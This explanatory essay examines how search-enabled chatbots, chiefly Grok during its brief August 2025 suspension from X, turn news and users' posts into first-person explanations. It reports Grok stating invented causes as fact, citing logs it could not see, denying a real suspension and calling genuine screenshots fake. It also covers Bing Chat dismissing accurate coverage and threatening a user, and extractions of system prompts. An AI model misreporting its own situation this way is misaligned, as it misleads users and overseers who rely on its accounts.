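# Chatbot explanations of incidents that repeat news and social-media coverage

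## What a search-enabled chatbot can know about an incident it was involved in

When something goes wrong with a chatbot, people often ask it what happened, and it usually answers in the first person. Such an answer is a self-explanation, meaning a chatbot's statement of why it did something or why something happened to it. In one much-reported case, on Monday 11 August 2025, Elon Musk's social network X suspended the account of Grok, the chatbot that his company xAI runs there. The suspension lasted around 20 minutes, according to The Daily Beast's *X Suspends Elon’s Chatbot After Grok Spews Hate Speech Again*. Once the account was back, a user asked Grok why X had suspended it. Gizmodo (2025) printed the full reply, which began, "Yes, I was briefly suspended due to inappropriate posts." Grok added that xAI had removed the posts and "implemented safeguards against hate speech", and that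 Grok was "back and focused on truth-seeking".

The reply states a cause and a remedy as if from first-hand knowledge, but gives no source for either. When The Daily Beast asked xAI for comment, the company pointed to a remark by Musk, who had called the suspension "just a dumb error" and added that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended". Musk had an interest in playing down an embarrassing answer, so his remark alone is weak evidence. A better test is to ask what text Grok could have drawn on when it produced the reply.

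### What the model has in front of it

Grok runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which word or symbol is likely to come next. (X's help page describes Grok in much the same terms.) To write a reply, the model predicts a word, adds it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete. Each prediction depends on the model's weights, which are numbers fixed by training, and on the context, which is the text the model is continuing. The context contains the system prompt (the instructions that the developer places before the user's message each time the model runs), the conversation so far, and whatever a search tool has fetched. A search tool is software that takes a query from the model, looks up web pages or posts, and adds their text to the context. A chatbot with such a tool is a search-enabled chatbot.

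The model generates each reply in a separate run. It did not experience the 20-minute suspension, and the suspension did not change its weights. If a reply mentions the suspension, either that information came from text in the context or the model made it up.

Products with a "memory" are only a partial exception. In May 2025 xAI published the system prompts for several versions of Grok on GitHub, where it now calls itself SpaceXAI and still lists the collection. *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), on the Chinese developer site Volcengine, reproduces them. The chat assistant's prompt describes the model as having memory, meaning access to details of earlier conversations with the same user. Software again supplies these details as text. They cover what the user and the chatbot wrote to each other, so they would include X's reasons for a suspension only if one of them had mentioned those reasons.

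The same collection shows how the bot that answers public posts worked that spring. First, one step produced an analysis of the post. A final prompt then gave the model the user's question, this analysis, and instructions for drafting the reply. These included treating the results as "a first-pass internet search" and expressing uncertainty where the model was unsure. The final prompt had no separate place for account records or notices from X's moderators, though the analysis could in principle have included them. xAI changed its prompts in July, so the August version may have differed in some details.

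### The routes by which facts can reach a reply

Training data is the slowest route. It can inform a model only about incidents that people had written about before training ended, such as a scandal of the previous year, and not about the events of that afternoon. The model also does not look anything up in this data, since xAI (2025) states in its answers to consumers' questions that the model no longer accesses it after training. The model has only what its weights have retained, without a record of the source. Grok 4, the version in service in August, had come out on 9 July, one day after Grok posted a series of antisemitic messages that forced xAI to take it offline. Even that earlier episode was therefore probably too recent for Grok 4's original training, though xAI may have trained the model further in the meantime. Training data matters more over a longer period, because X reserves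 the right to pass public posts and people's exchanges with Grok to xAI for training. A later model may have learned about the August suspension from posts about it, including Grok's own.

A chatbot can use its system prompt to explain incidents that the developer's instructions caused. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes an example from February 2025. Users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X and asked to see its "thought process". Grok answered that it had instructions to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, then confirmed that an employee had made such a change. Grok could answer correctly because those instructions were in its context.

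A chatbot that can read its instructions cannot tell from that alone which of them caused the incident. After the antisemitic posts of July, xAI published a technical account of the cause, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. To find the lines responsible, the company had run "multiple ablations and experiments", which means removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour changed. A model writing a single reply runs no such tests, so it can repeat an instruction but only guess at its effect.

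A developer could also brief the model on an event through the system prompt, for example by adding the official reason for a suspension. xAI probably did not do this on 11 August, because Grok's replies that day contradicted one another.

A chatbot can also learn about an incident from the user's question and the thread above it. If the incident happened in the conversation, these can supply nearly everything. A chatbot that got a sum wrong three messages ago can go back over the faulty working in its context, although why it made the mistake is harder to establish. For events elsewhere, the thread contains only what its participants know or believe. A user who asks "why were you suspended?" tells the model that a suspension took place, and one who asks whether it was over Gaza also supplies a possible reason. Such material can strongly influence a chatbot's response. The July account that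 Willison quoted listed, among other causes, an instruction that had led Grok to prioritise "adhering to prior posts in the thread" over responding responsibly.

A search-enabled chatbot can draw on outsiders' public accounts of any incident, including one from the past hour. According to X, Grok can decide whether to search public posts and the web before it answers. The results may well include text about Grok. In July 2025, xAI acknowledged in another statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the model had searched the internet when people asked for its surname and had picked up a viral meme.

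A search can return only what people have already published, and on 11 August they had published little about the suspension. Dawn's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025) reported two days later that nobody had provided an official explanation. A search in the first hours could have found users' guesses, screenshots of the suspended account, and old coverage of the July scandal. It could also have found the standard notice that X shows in place of a suspended account, which Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s Chatbot Grok Says It Was Suspended* quoted: "X suspends accounts which violate X rules." Anybody who read that notice and remembered the July scandal could have guessed "inappropriate posts" without knowing anything else about the suspension.

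An echo is a self-explanation that takes its content from public accounts of the same incident, with no other access to the facts. A confabulation is a plausible account with no source for the particular facts it states. If the model does not search, and nothing else in the context gives a reason, it can still produce a fluent explanation because it generates likely text. The reply of 11 August could be an echo, a confabulation, or a mix of both. The search trace, a record of what Grok searched for and which results it read, would help to tell them apart, but the reply users saw did not include it.

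The remaining route is through logs and internal records, and only this route could have given the chatbot X's actual reason before X made it public. If a company connects a chatbot to its server logs, moderation queue or staff incident notes, the chatbot can report on outages, deletions and enforcement decisions. It then has inside access, meaning a route to facts about the incident that outsiders lack. X says that Grok can access public posts and the web, and that X shares some of a user's profile, posts and interests with Grok to tailor its answers. X describes no link to enforcement records.

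### A decision made outside the model

Even if Grok had complete insight into its own workings, and could trace every post it wrote that day to the weights and instructions that produced it, it could not tell anyone why X suspended the account. Either a person at X or an automatic filter made that decision, and the grounds for it are in X's systems. Those systems may also belong to a different company from Grok's developer, xAI, which described itself in May 2025 as separate from X Corp., although Musk owned both.

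Something Grok posted may have triggered the suspension. If so, the model's workings would bear on how the post came to be written, but the post's role in the suspension would still be a fact about X's enforcement. Grok could only infer that role from the posts on its timeline and X's published rules, which any user could see. Research into whether language models can report accurately on their own internal states is therefore largely irrelevant to incidents of this type, because a model could pass every such test and still have nothing to report about the suspension.

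### One account, two kinds of author

People on X ask Grok questions by tagging @grok in a post. Grok replies publicly beneath the post, often in fewer than 450 characters, as Czopek notes. heise online's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X* reported the arrival of this feature in March 2025. No one at xAI reads the replies before they are posted.

xAI has also used the account for statements of its own. On 8 July 2025, as the antisemitic posts spread, @grok announced: "We are aware of recent posts made by Grok". The statement went on to describe what xAI was doing about them. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) attributed the announcement to xAI. Czopek, quoting the same post, wrote that "Grok said" it. An apology followed later in the month through the same account. It traced the trouble to "an update to a code path upstream of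 the @grok bot", as Rizwan (2025), in *Grok Pulled Offline, Then Reappears. Did Israel-Gaza Comments Spark It?*, records. Willison credited the technical account of the July failure to "@grok, presumably trying to explain Mecha-Hitler", after the name that Grok had given itself in some of the offending posts.

Staff almost certainly wrote the apology and the technical account, since these describe an investigation and ablations, which a chatbot does not carry out when replying to a post. The company statements also use "we", while the generated replies mostly use "I". But a screenshot of either kind of post shows the same name and picture, with nothing to mark whether staff or the chatbot wrote it. Someone who had seen @grok correctly explain the July failure, with engineering detail, had some reason to expect the same of it in August.

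Grok may also have reused wording from the company's statement of 8 July. As quoted by Bloomberg Government, the statement contains the phrases "inappropriate posts", "hate speech" and "truth-seeking", and all three appear in Grok's reply five weeks later about a different event. The overlap isn't proof, since these phrases are common in discussions of Grok.

### Why people ask Grok at all

People who tag Grok are mostly using it to look things up, and few are thinking about system prompts. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on @grok in the last seven days of August 2025. That week was unusually busy, possibly because of a marketing video; the hourly average over their three months of data is equivalent to about 3.9 million posts a week. Grok replied to about 62% of them.

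To find out what people wanted, the researchers collected 41,735 English-language interactions between 15 August and 17 November, starting four days after the suspension. They checked another language model's labels against their own on 100 cases, found good but far from perfect agreement, and then had the model sort the interactions into categories. General information-seeking accounted for 51% of interactions and fact-checking for 21.7%, with some counted as both. Questions about Grok or AI made up 6.9%, and requests for information about X or its users made up 4.6%.

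Half of Grok's replies had 20 or fewer views after 48 hours, but the person who asked usually wanted to learn something. Users on the platform routinely ask @grok "is this true?", and a question about @grok's own suspension looks like the same kind of request.

Some users treat Grok as if it had inside knowledge of X. Mei and colleagues found people asking it whether X banned certain words and why X was censoring their accounts, as they believed it was. People also asked Grok why X had deactivated it and whether political bias had played a part. The study sorted such exchanges by type and did not measure whether the answers were correct.

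## Grok's conflicting accounts of its suspension in August 2025

On 11 August 2025, many users asked Grok why X had suspended it. Its answers disagreed on almost every point, including whether X had suspended it. X has never given an official cause, so outsiders cannot simply check the answers against it. But journalists recorded a good deal of what Grok wrote, in enough detail to establish a rough order of events and rule out some of its claims.

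### Monday 11 August and the following day

Users first noticed the suspension on Monday afternoon, according to Mediaite, when @grok's page began to show X's standard notice. Screenshots spread quickly. Sportskeeda's *WTF?* (2025) records a joke by the British broadcaster Piers Morgan, who wrote that he wanted to ask Grok why X had suspended it but couldn't, because X had suspended it. A suspended account cannot post, so @grok gave all its explanations on X after its return, and users had the whole suspension to swap their own theories.

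Estimates of how long the suspension lasted vary. *Elon Musk's Grok claims it was suspended from X for accusing Israel* (Herbert, 2025) cites Rolling Stone's estimate of roughly 15 minutes. The Deep Dive's *Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Briefly Suspended From X Platform* gives 15 to 20 minutes, and Gizmodo, based on users' accounts, gives less than 30. None of these outlets printed a start or end time, so the estimates may differ only because people checked at different times.

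Grok's last reply before the suspension was to an account that had posted a sex video, according to Mediaite. In *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Brief Suspension Amid Controversial Responses*, Harikrishnan (2025) adds that a user had asked Grok to identify a woman in the video, and that Grok had replied that it could not. That reply later disappeared.

When the account came back, it posted, "Zup beaches, I'm back and more based than ever!" ("Based" is internet slang for saying what one thinks regardless of disapproval.) The Hill's *Grok account briefly suspended on X* (2025) quotes this and a boast from the same day about Grok's App Store ranking. Neither looks like an answer to a user's question, so xAI's staff may have written both. The account had also lost its verification mark for a time, and Analytics Insight's *Musk's Grok AI Briefly Suspended on X for Claiming Israel Commits Genocide*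 (2025) reports that a gold tick had turned blue. According to The Daily Beast, Business Insider saw a sexually explicit video at the top of the account's replies. This was probably the video that Grok had been answering when the suspension began.

According to Rizwan, Grok first called the screenshot of the notice a fake, and only then gave reasons for a suspension. NBC News reported in *xAI's Grok offers political explanations for why it was pulled offline* that some of the replies were gone by Monday evening, but did not say who had removed them. Analytics Insight says xAI took down most of them, but names no source.

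On Tuesday a reporter from the news agency AFP questioned Grok and got two further explanations. According to Justice Info's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims*, a copy of the agency's report, Grok said that a July update had loosened its filters and that Musk was censoring it. By then the incident had a public record, and some of Grok's answers summarised that record. One, which The Hill obtained, called the reason "unclear, as no official statement from X or xAI has been provided" and referred to Grok in the third person, mentioning what "Grok itself claimed in now-deleted posts". The New Arab's *Grok suspended on X over posts accusing Israel of Gaza genocide* (2025) reports a reply that repeated Musk's phrase "dumb error". eKantipur's *X suspended Groke* (2025) reports another in which Grok said it had given conflicting reasons.

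### The explanations side by side

Some of Grok's replies are better documented than others. NDTV (2025) embedded several as posts, with the account name and date. Gizmodo saw the main reply about Gaza only in screenshots posted by users, which it could not verify. Other replies are available as short quotations in news reports, such as Al-Sibai's *Grok Offers Bizarre Explanations for Why It Was Deactivated*, Daily Sabah's *xAI's chatbot Grok shut down briefly after Gaza genocide post* (2025) and Arab News' *xAI temporarily suspends Grok after Gaza genocide remarks* (2025). The French and Portuguese replies have fewer sources. eKantipur credits them to Business Insider, and Rizwan quotes the French one in X's own translation.

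In the table, ICJ stands for the International Court of Justice and BJS for the US Bureau of Justice Statistics.

| Explanation | Wording | Language | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements on genocide in Gaza | "after I stated that Israel and the US are committing genocide in Gaza" | English | NBC News, Justice Info, Mediaite; Gizmodo (unverified screenshots) |
| Hateful conduct rules, applied to posts on Gaza | "generated content flagged as violating hateful conduct rules" | English | Analytics Insight, NDTV |
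| Automated flag | "an automated flag on a response citing ICJ reports on Gaza" | English | Daily Sabah |
| Mass reports | "flagged as hateful conduct likely due to mass reporting" | English | Al-Sibai |
| Mass reports by pro-Israel users | "primarily from pro-Israel users and advocacy groups, per X logs" | English | The New Arab |
| Users flagging incorrect answers | Paraphrase only | Not stated | NBC News, Justice Info |
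| "Inappropriate posts" | "briefly suspended due to inappropriate posts" | English | Gizmodo, The Daily Beast |
| Replies seen as antisemitic | "hateful conduct, stemming from responses seen as antisemitic" | English | NDTV, Rizwan |
| Homicide statistics by race | "quoting FBI/BJS stats on homicide rates by race" | French, translated | Rizwan |
| Bugs or mass reports | "bugs or mass reports" | Portuguese, translated | Rizwan |
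| Platform error | "platform glitch" | English | Arab News, Harikrishnan |
| Fault in Grok | "a glitch causing inappropriate posts that violated X's hate speech rules" | English | Al-Sibai |
| Identifying a person in adult content | "identifying an individual in adult content" | English | Herbert, from Rolling Stone |
| Content refinements by xAI (as the reason the suspension ended) | "The suspension has been lifted after refinements" | English | Herbert, from Rolling Stone |
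| July update | "a recent update (in July) that loosened my filters" | English as quoted | Justice Info |
| Censorship by Musk | "Musk and xAI are censoring me" | English as quoted | Justice Info |
| No suspension took place | "I'm back and was never suspended" | English | NDTV; similar replies in Gizmodo and Al-Sibai |

Grok stated some of these explanations more confidently than others. The reply about antisemitism, which NDTV reproduces in full, includes the words "Official details are unclear", and the reply about mass reporting that Al-Sibai quotes includes the word "likely". By contrast, the reply that blamed pro-Israel groups cited "X logs" as its source. X does not describe Grok as having access to such logs, and the reply soon disappeared.

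### Which explanations are compatible

Some of the replies only seem to conflict, because they address different parts of the suspension. A full explanation would identify the offending post and the rule X applied, and might also cover how X learned of the post and why Grok wrote it. The claim of "mass reports" concerns how X learned of the post, and the claim of "hateful conduct" concerns the rule, so both are compatible with a post about Gaza or one about race and homicide. The claim about the July update concerns why Grok wrote such posts.

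Several of the replies fit together into one story, in which a July update loosened Grok's filters, Grok accused Israel and the United States of genocide, users who objected reported it in large numbers, and an automatic system suspended the account for hateful conduct. Musk's "dumb error" comment also fits if the system was wrong to suspend the account. Grok came close to this version when it wrote that X had "misflagged" its Gaza statement as hate speech, as The New Arab reports. But this consistency is weak evidence that the story is true, because nearly every part of it comes from Grok's own replies.

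The reply about antisemitism includes the phrase "echoing the July 2025 incident", which suggests that it refers to something more like the posts in which Grok had praised Hitler, though it could also describe the same Gaza posts as their critics saw them. Al-Sibai also found a reply that attributed the suspension partly to "earlier incidents in July".

The replies that name different offending posts are harder to reconcile. X could have acted on several posts at once, but each of these replies presents a single cause as the whole reason. The reply about adult content cites X's sensitive media policy, which covers intimate images shared without consent, while the Gaza replies cite the policy on hateful conduct. The adult-content reply also gives the offence as identifying somebody, but according to Harikrishnan, Grok's last reply before the suspension said that it could not identify the woman.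 Grok may have named someone in a different post, but no outlet points to one.

The "platform glitch" and Gaza explanations could both be true if a filter misread a post about Gaza. If a fault would have taken the account down whatever Grok had written, every explanation that names a post would be false. In Al-Sibai's quotation, the glitch is instead a fault in Grok, and X's enforcement worked as intended.

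Grok also contradicted itself about Musk. Its reply on hateful conduct rules, which Analytics Insight prints in full, said "Elon isn't directly controlling me". A day later Grok told AFP's reporter that Musk and xAI were "constantly fiddling with my settings". The second statement does not explain the suspension, and the table includes it only because Grok made it when questioned about the suspension.

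Besides giving a cause, many of the replies claim that xAI had added new safeguards, refined filters or made unspecified "refinements". xAI would have had to make these changes within hours. Herbert and Harikrishnan both saw little sign of them. After its return, Grok went on describing the war in Gaza as genocide and answering requests to name people in pornographic videos. In one case, Harikrishnan reports, it supplied a woman's full name and her social media accounts. Daily Sabah, by contrast, quotes an answer from after the return, "War crimes likely, but not proven genocide", and presents it as a change of position. The New Arab found both kinds of answer in circulation. Grok's replies vary from one run to the next anyway, so one milder answer is weak evidence that anyone had edited the system.

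### The denials

A claim that no suspension took place contradicts everything else in the table, and it is false. Many people saw the notice, Musk treated the suspension as real, and xAI referred a journalist to his remark about it. However, in the reply that Gizmodo quotes, Grok called itself "fully operational and unsuspended on X", which was true when it posted the reply. In another reply, in Al-Sibai's report, Grok argued that if X had suspended the account, "I couldn't reply to you!" This shows that the account was active at the time of the reply, but not that it had been active half an hour earlier.

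The denial that NDTV embedded is less consistent. Grok wrote that it was "back" and also that it "was never suspended". It called the screenshot fake but, in the same sentence, traced it to "a July 2025 glitch", which would more naturally suggest that the screenshot was real but old. According to Al-Sibai, Grok also called the images "fabricated" several times when users showed them to it, so showing it evidence did not reliably correct its answer.

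### Musk's remarks

Musk commented at least three times. According to Sportskeeda, when a user wrote that Grok had "been sent to the naughty step once again", he replied, "Man, we sure shoot ourselves in the foot a lot!" Al-Sibai places this remark during the suspension, and The Daily Beast places it afterward. In a second post, quoted by both NDTV and Analytics Insight, he wrote, "As this situation illustrates, we even do dumb stuff to ourselves." In a third, he responded to Grok's claims about Gaza by saying that the suspension was "just a dumb error" and that Grok did not know the reason for it. The Hill dates this response to Monday.

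The "we" and "ourselves" imply that the fault lay within Musk's own companies, but he did not say who or what had made the error, or whether a particular post had triggered it. NDTV adds that he blamed internal misunderstandings at X and xAI, but it quotes no words to that effect, so this may be the outlet's reading of the remarks it does quote. Later retellings describe the error more specifically than he did. In January 2026, IBTimes UK's *Did Elon Musk Pause Grok AI After It Labels Trump A 'Pedophile'* said he had dismissed the suspension as a platform error and not a policy decision.

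Musk's description of the suspension as "just a dumb error" does not refute the Gaza explanation, though several outlets contrasted the two as if it did. If an automatic filter had suspended the account over a post about Gaza, and X's staff thought this absurd and reversed it, Musk could naturally have called the event a dumb error. He also said that Grok did not know the reason, but Grok could still have guessed correctly. If his statement is true, Grok had no basis for its answer.

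### What remains unknown about the cause

The suspension notice refers to a breach of X's rules, but this is standard wording and does not establish that X had found a breach in this case. It is also unknown whether a person or an automated system suspended the account, or whether user reports contributed.

Al-Sibai looked for the original Gaza post that Grok had cited and could not find it. The New Arab and Daily Sabah nevertheless say the Gaza statements came before the suspension, without pointing to a dated post. They may well be right about the order, since Grok had called the war a genocide as early as March, as The New Arab notes, and Harikrishnan describes Grok sharply criticizing Israel in the days before 11 August. The link between any such statement and X's decision is doubtful. Al-Sibai thought it strange that X would suspend its own chatbot for something that millions of people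 post every day. That is a fair objection if a person at X chose to suspend the account, but it is weaker if an automatic filter did, because a filter might not treat @grok differently from any other account.

Journalists found other posts by Grok that could have drawn complaints and led to its suspension, but Grok's recorded explanations do not mention them. The Deep Dive mentions screenshots of a deleted post from the Sunday in which Grok called Donald Trump "the most notorious criminal" in Washington. Al-Sibai reports that in the preceding days Grok had described harmless pictures of a cloudy sky and a metal coupling as antisemitic dog whistles.

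The number of Grok's posts is a problem for all such candidates. The averages that Mei and colleagues measured over the following three months imply roughly four replies a second. At that rate, somebody searching the hours before the suspension would almost certainly find a post that might have broken a rule, whatever the true cause. The pornography reply came last, which counts in its favor, but some reply had to come last, and it need not have had anything to do with the suspension.

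X, xAI and their former employees do not seem to have given any later explanation. IBTimes UK returned to the episode in January 2026 because of a new rumour that Musk had paused Grok over its answers about Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu. The article states that the Gaza posts triggered the August suspension but cites no company source, and it says the relevant facts "remain opaque".

### Whether users named Gaza before Grok did

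If users were already blaming Grok's comments on Gaza during the suspension, Grok could have picked up that explanation from their posts. If Grok was the first to give the explanation, it may have drawn on its own earlier posts or made it up, and the users who repeated it were following Grok.

Users had at least a quarter of an hour to guess at the reason for the suspension before Grok could post anything, and Gaza was an obvious guess. Grok had criticised Israel, and Gizmodo reports that it was also at the centre of a row in France that August because it had wrongly identified a photograph of a malnourished girl in Gaza as an old picture from Yemen. None of the posts quoted in the coverage from during the suspension, including Morgan's joke and the one about the naughty step, mentions Gaza. But reporters picked out only a handful of posts, so this is weak evidence that users weren't guessing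 Gaza.

Mediaite's article is weak evidence that the Gaza explanation came from Grok. The original text covers the suspension, Grok's return and the pornographic video, but doesn't mention Gaza. An update below it adds the Gaza explanation and attributes it to Grok. If a theory about Gaza had already been all over X, the reporter might have mentioned it in the original text, though not necessarily.

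NBC News reported that Grok "repeatedly stated without prompting" that the Gaza statement was the reason for its suspension. This appears to conflict with Mediaite's coverage, in which Grok was answering a user who asked why X had suspended it. NBC News may have meant that users had not mentioned Gaza. If so, Grok did not get the reason from their questions, at least in the replies that NBC News saw, but it could still have found it through a search.

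Ilan Gabet was probably repeating Grok's own account in a French post of 11 August, reproduced by IBTimes UK. He stated as fact that X had suspended Grok for saying that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. His wording is very close to Grok's, and the post carries no time of day that could show he wrote it first. A post by Yashar Ali, which Gizmodo embedded, openly attributes the account to Grok, beginning with "Grok says".

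It is unclear whether Grok took the Gaza explanation from users or users took it from Grok. Exact posting times would settle this, and in principle they can be recovered from the number that identifies each X post, which encodes the time. For example, i24NEWS's *Grok AI chatbot suspended after Gaza comments* includes a link to what appears to be a post by Musk praising Grok, and the number in the link converts to 20:56 UTC (4:56 p.m. in New York) on 11 August. That post doesn't show where the Gaza explanation began. Published versions of the posts that could show it give the text and date but leave out the number, and many of Grok's own replies are gone. Anyone who saved links to Grok's first Gaza reply and to the earliest user post making the same guess could put the two in order.

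## How posts and news coverage get into a chatbot's account of itself

Unless its developer has arranged otherwise, a search-enabled chatbot looks up the answer to a question about itself, just as it would for a question about a football match. The text it finds goes through several steps before it reaches the reply, and most of these steps can remove details that a reader would need to judge where a claim came from.

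### From the question to the search results

In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected 169,137 requests to @grok, with Grok's replies, from 7 March to 28 May 2025. Users made 79.8% of the requests inside existing threads, where the software can put other people's earlier posts into the context along with the question. In a thread about why X suspended Grok, the participants' theories may therefore reach the model before it has searched for anything.

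If the model does search, it first generates a query as it would any other text, and the software sends the query to a search engine instead of showing it to the user as an answer. *grok* (2026), an unofficial collection of Grok's prompts, lists the search tools Grok had in July 2025 and February 2026, including a web search, a keyword search of X, and a tool that fetches a post with the thread around it. The model composes the query from what is in its context, so the user's wording strongly affects it. If a user asks "were you suspended over Gaza?", the query will probably contain "Gaza" and mainly find posts that mention Gaza. The search results can then repeat the user's own guess and appear to confirm it.

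In the collection, the keyword search of X sorts posts by "Top" unless the model asks for "Latest". The July 2025 version returned ten posts by default, and the February 2026 version returns three. The tool's description doesn't define "Top", but it presumably favours posts that have drawn a lot of attention. That is a reasonable way to find out what people are talking about, but a poor way to find someone who knows why an account went down, because good jokes will usually rank above posts pointing out that nobody knows the reason.

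Some of the material also changes before it reaches the model. When the assistant opens a web page, a separate language model first summarizes the page, following the assistant's instructions. If the summary leaves out "according to one user", the model that writes the reply does not receive those words.

Much of what Grok retrieves comes from X. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected chatbot conversations that users had made public through share links, including 14,415 with Grok from December 2024 to October 2025. In the 8,242 Grok conversations that showed sources, Grok cited X 40,624 times, more than three times as often as Wikipedia (12,507). Most of the other leading sources were established news outlets. These conversations took place on Grok's own site rather than in replies on X, and users chose which ones to share, so the proportions may differ for the reply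 bot. Still, when a chatbot that cites X this often is asked about an incident there, it is likely to read mostly what X's users have written about it.

Replies on X involve an extra step: in the May 2025 design, the model wrote them from an analysis produced earlier in the process. The final prompt, as reproduced in the collection, includes a warning that the results in the analysis "are NOT your beliefs". This should discourage Grok from adopting users' guesses. But the prompt has no instruction to say who made a claim, and if the analysis leaves that information out, the model can't restore it.

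### How "users think" becomes "I was"

Suppose a social network suspends the account of a chatbot called Marlow for half an hour, on a day when Marlow has been posting about a city's mayor. The example and all the wording in the table are invented.

| Step | Text (constructed) |
|---|---|
| User's question | Why were you suspended earlier? |
| Search query | Marlow chatbot suspended reason |
| Post that the search returns | Lots of users think Marlow was suspended for its statements about the mayor. Nothing official yet. |
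| Analysis passed to the final step | Marlow was reportedly suspended for its statements about the mayor. |
| Reply | I was suspended for my statements about the mayor. |

The model changed "Marlow" to "I", which is correct because the system prompt names it Marlow and the user asked "why were you". If an encyclopedia gave Marlow's launch date as 2024, "I launched in 2024" would be a good answer. The model also shortened "lots of users think" and "nothing official yet" to "reportedly" in its analysis, then left "reportedly" out of its reply.

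Either change alone would do little harm. "Users think I was suspended for my statements about the mayor" still names the source. "Marlow was suspended for its statements about the mayor" names no source, but a reader can notice that and ask who says so. After both changes, readers have much less reason to ask, because the first person makes Marlow seem to be the source. They assume that a person who writes "I was suspended for" was told the reason or was at least present, but Marlow is repeating a stranger's post.

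Training probably also makes a chatbot more likely to state the reason for an incident as fact, even when the text in its context is more tentative. Language models learn from text written by people, and people explaining what happened to them usually just give the reason. They seldom report what others are saying about it.

The short reply format on X may make this worse, but it doesn't force it. The constructed reply is 50 characters long. "Users think I was suspended for my statements about the mayor, but the company hasn't said" takes about 40 more, and the prompt in the collection allows 750. Some of Grok's replies in August did call the official details unclear. Still, a model that has to be brief must leave something out, and the clause about who believes a claim is easy to cut. Readers on X also have a harder time checking sources. Yan and colleagues note that Grok's own site shows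 web pages and X posts in a separate pane, so a reader there can look up the source even if the answer doesn't name it. A reply under a post on X usually appears by itself. The outdated instructions that xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts of July 2025 even included one against giving links or citations.

*@Grok Is This True?*, by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, provides indirect evidence that the reply bot's set-up matters. The researchers analysed 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity, another chatbot with an account on X. Grok's verdicts agreed with those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, compared with 64.0% agreement among the fact-checkers themselves. Versions of Grok accessed through the developers' interface agreed with the humans more often than the bot on X did. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, since the two set-ups can also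 differ in their prompts, searches and models.

### Bing Chat in February 2023

Chatbots were retrieving coverage of themselves well before Grok had an account that answered questions. Microsoft launched Bing Chat, one of the first widely used chatbots with web search, in February 2023. Within days Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford, got it to print its system prompt, which gave its internal code name as Sydney. The technology site Ars Technica reported this. When users asked Bing Chat about the article, it read the article and called it a hoax, although Microsoft confirmed that the prompt was genuine.

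Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, had posted the instructions on Twitter. When he later asked Bing Chat what it knew about him, it searched the web, found out what he had done, and told him he was a threat to its security and privacy.

In both exchanges, Bing Chat responded to public text about itself in the first person, as the injured party. But it contradicted the article, which was accurate, much as Grok later called genuine screenshots of its suspension fake. Retrieved text seems to determine what a chatbot talks about more reliably than whether it agrees with that text.

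### Grok's searches for Musk and for Grok

Direct evidence that Grok looked itself up dates from the month before the suspension. On 11 July 2025, two days after the release of Grok 4, Willison (*Grok*, 2025) published a search trace from his own paid account. He had asked, "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict", and told Grok to answer in one word. Grok searched the web for Musk's stance on the conflict, then searched X for posts from Musk's account containing words such as "Israel" and "Gaza". It found 10 web pages and 19 posts, and answered "Israel".

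Willison was repeating a test by Jeremy Howard, a data scientist. Gizmodo described Howard's recording of it. In Howard's run, Grok consulted 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages. *Grok searches for Elon Musk’s opinion before answering tough questions* reports Howard's count that 54 of those 64 citations were about Musk. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes a line from another user's trace: "As Grok, built by xAI, alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered".

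A trace from a different user, which Willison reproduced, is closer to a self-explanation. The question was the same, but this time Grok searched X for posts by @grok about Israel and Palestine. It found no recent ones and turned to the web with the query "Grok AI stance on Israel Palestine conflict". The sources on display included Al Jazeera, NPR and CNN, and the trace counted 40 web pages in all. Grok answered "Palestine". The user had asked for an opinion in the second person, the model had looked for its own opinion in the third person, and the reply gave a position as Grok's own. (The user had asked for one word, so in this case there was no room for attribution.)

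The different searches may not have caused the opposite answers, because Grok's replies vary between runs anyway. The effect of the word "you" is somewhat clearer. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok ran three web searches and two searches of X, and wrote a long answer with a table of arguments from both sides. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that Grok did not consult Musk's posts when asked about the best type of mango.

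The system prompt contained no instruction to do any of this. Willison's best guess was that Grok used two facts, that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, to work out where its opinions might be found. He described Grok as having "a weird sense of identity".

xAI confirmed the main points on 15 July, in the statement that Willison (2025), in *xAI*, quoted. Asked "What do you think?", the model had reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, and had then searched for what xAI or Musk might have said. Asked for its surname, it had searched the internet because it did not have one, and had picked up a viral meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler". Both admissions embarrassed the company, and xAI could check its own traces, so there is little reason to doubt them.

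The surname case is more useful here because it concerns a fact about Grok rather than an opinion. Grok used the name "MechaHitler" in posts on 8 July. Users turned this into a meme, the meme appeared in search results, and within days Grok 4 was giving "MechaHitler" as its own name. A reader who didn't know about the search could easily have taken the answer as a disclosure about the model.

A search can return Grok's earlier replies as well as other people's posts, so a guess Grok makes could become a source for what it writes later. *What did Elon change?* (2025), a study of Grokipedia, the online encyclopedia that xAI produces with Grok, found hundreds of citations to the @grok account and 1,050 to links of the type people use to share conversations with Grok. In one such conversation, Grok ended by saying that some of the "dirt" it had supplied was solid and some speculative.

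Even a chatbot's quotation of its own system prompt may come from the web. In July 2025 a user got Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version of Grok 4, to print what looked like its instructions. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the model might have searched the web and found the ordinary Grok 4's prompt, which was already public. He could not tell whether it had, because Grok 4 Heavy did not show how it produced its answer.

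### Posts already in the thread

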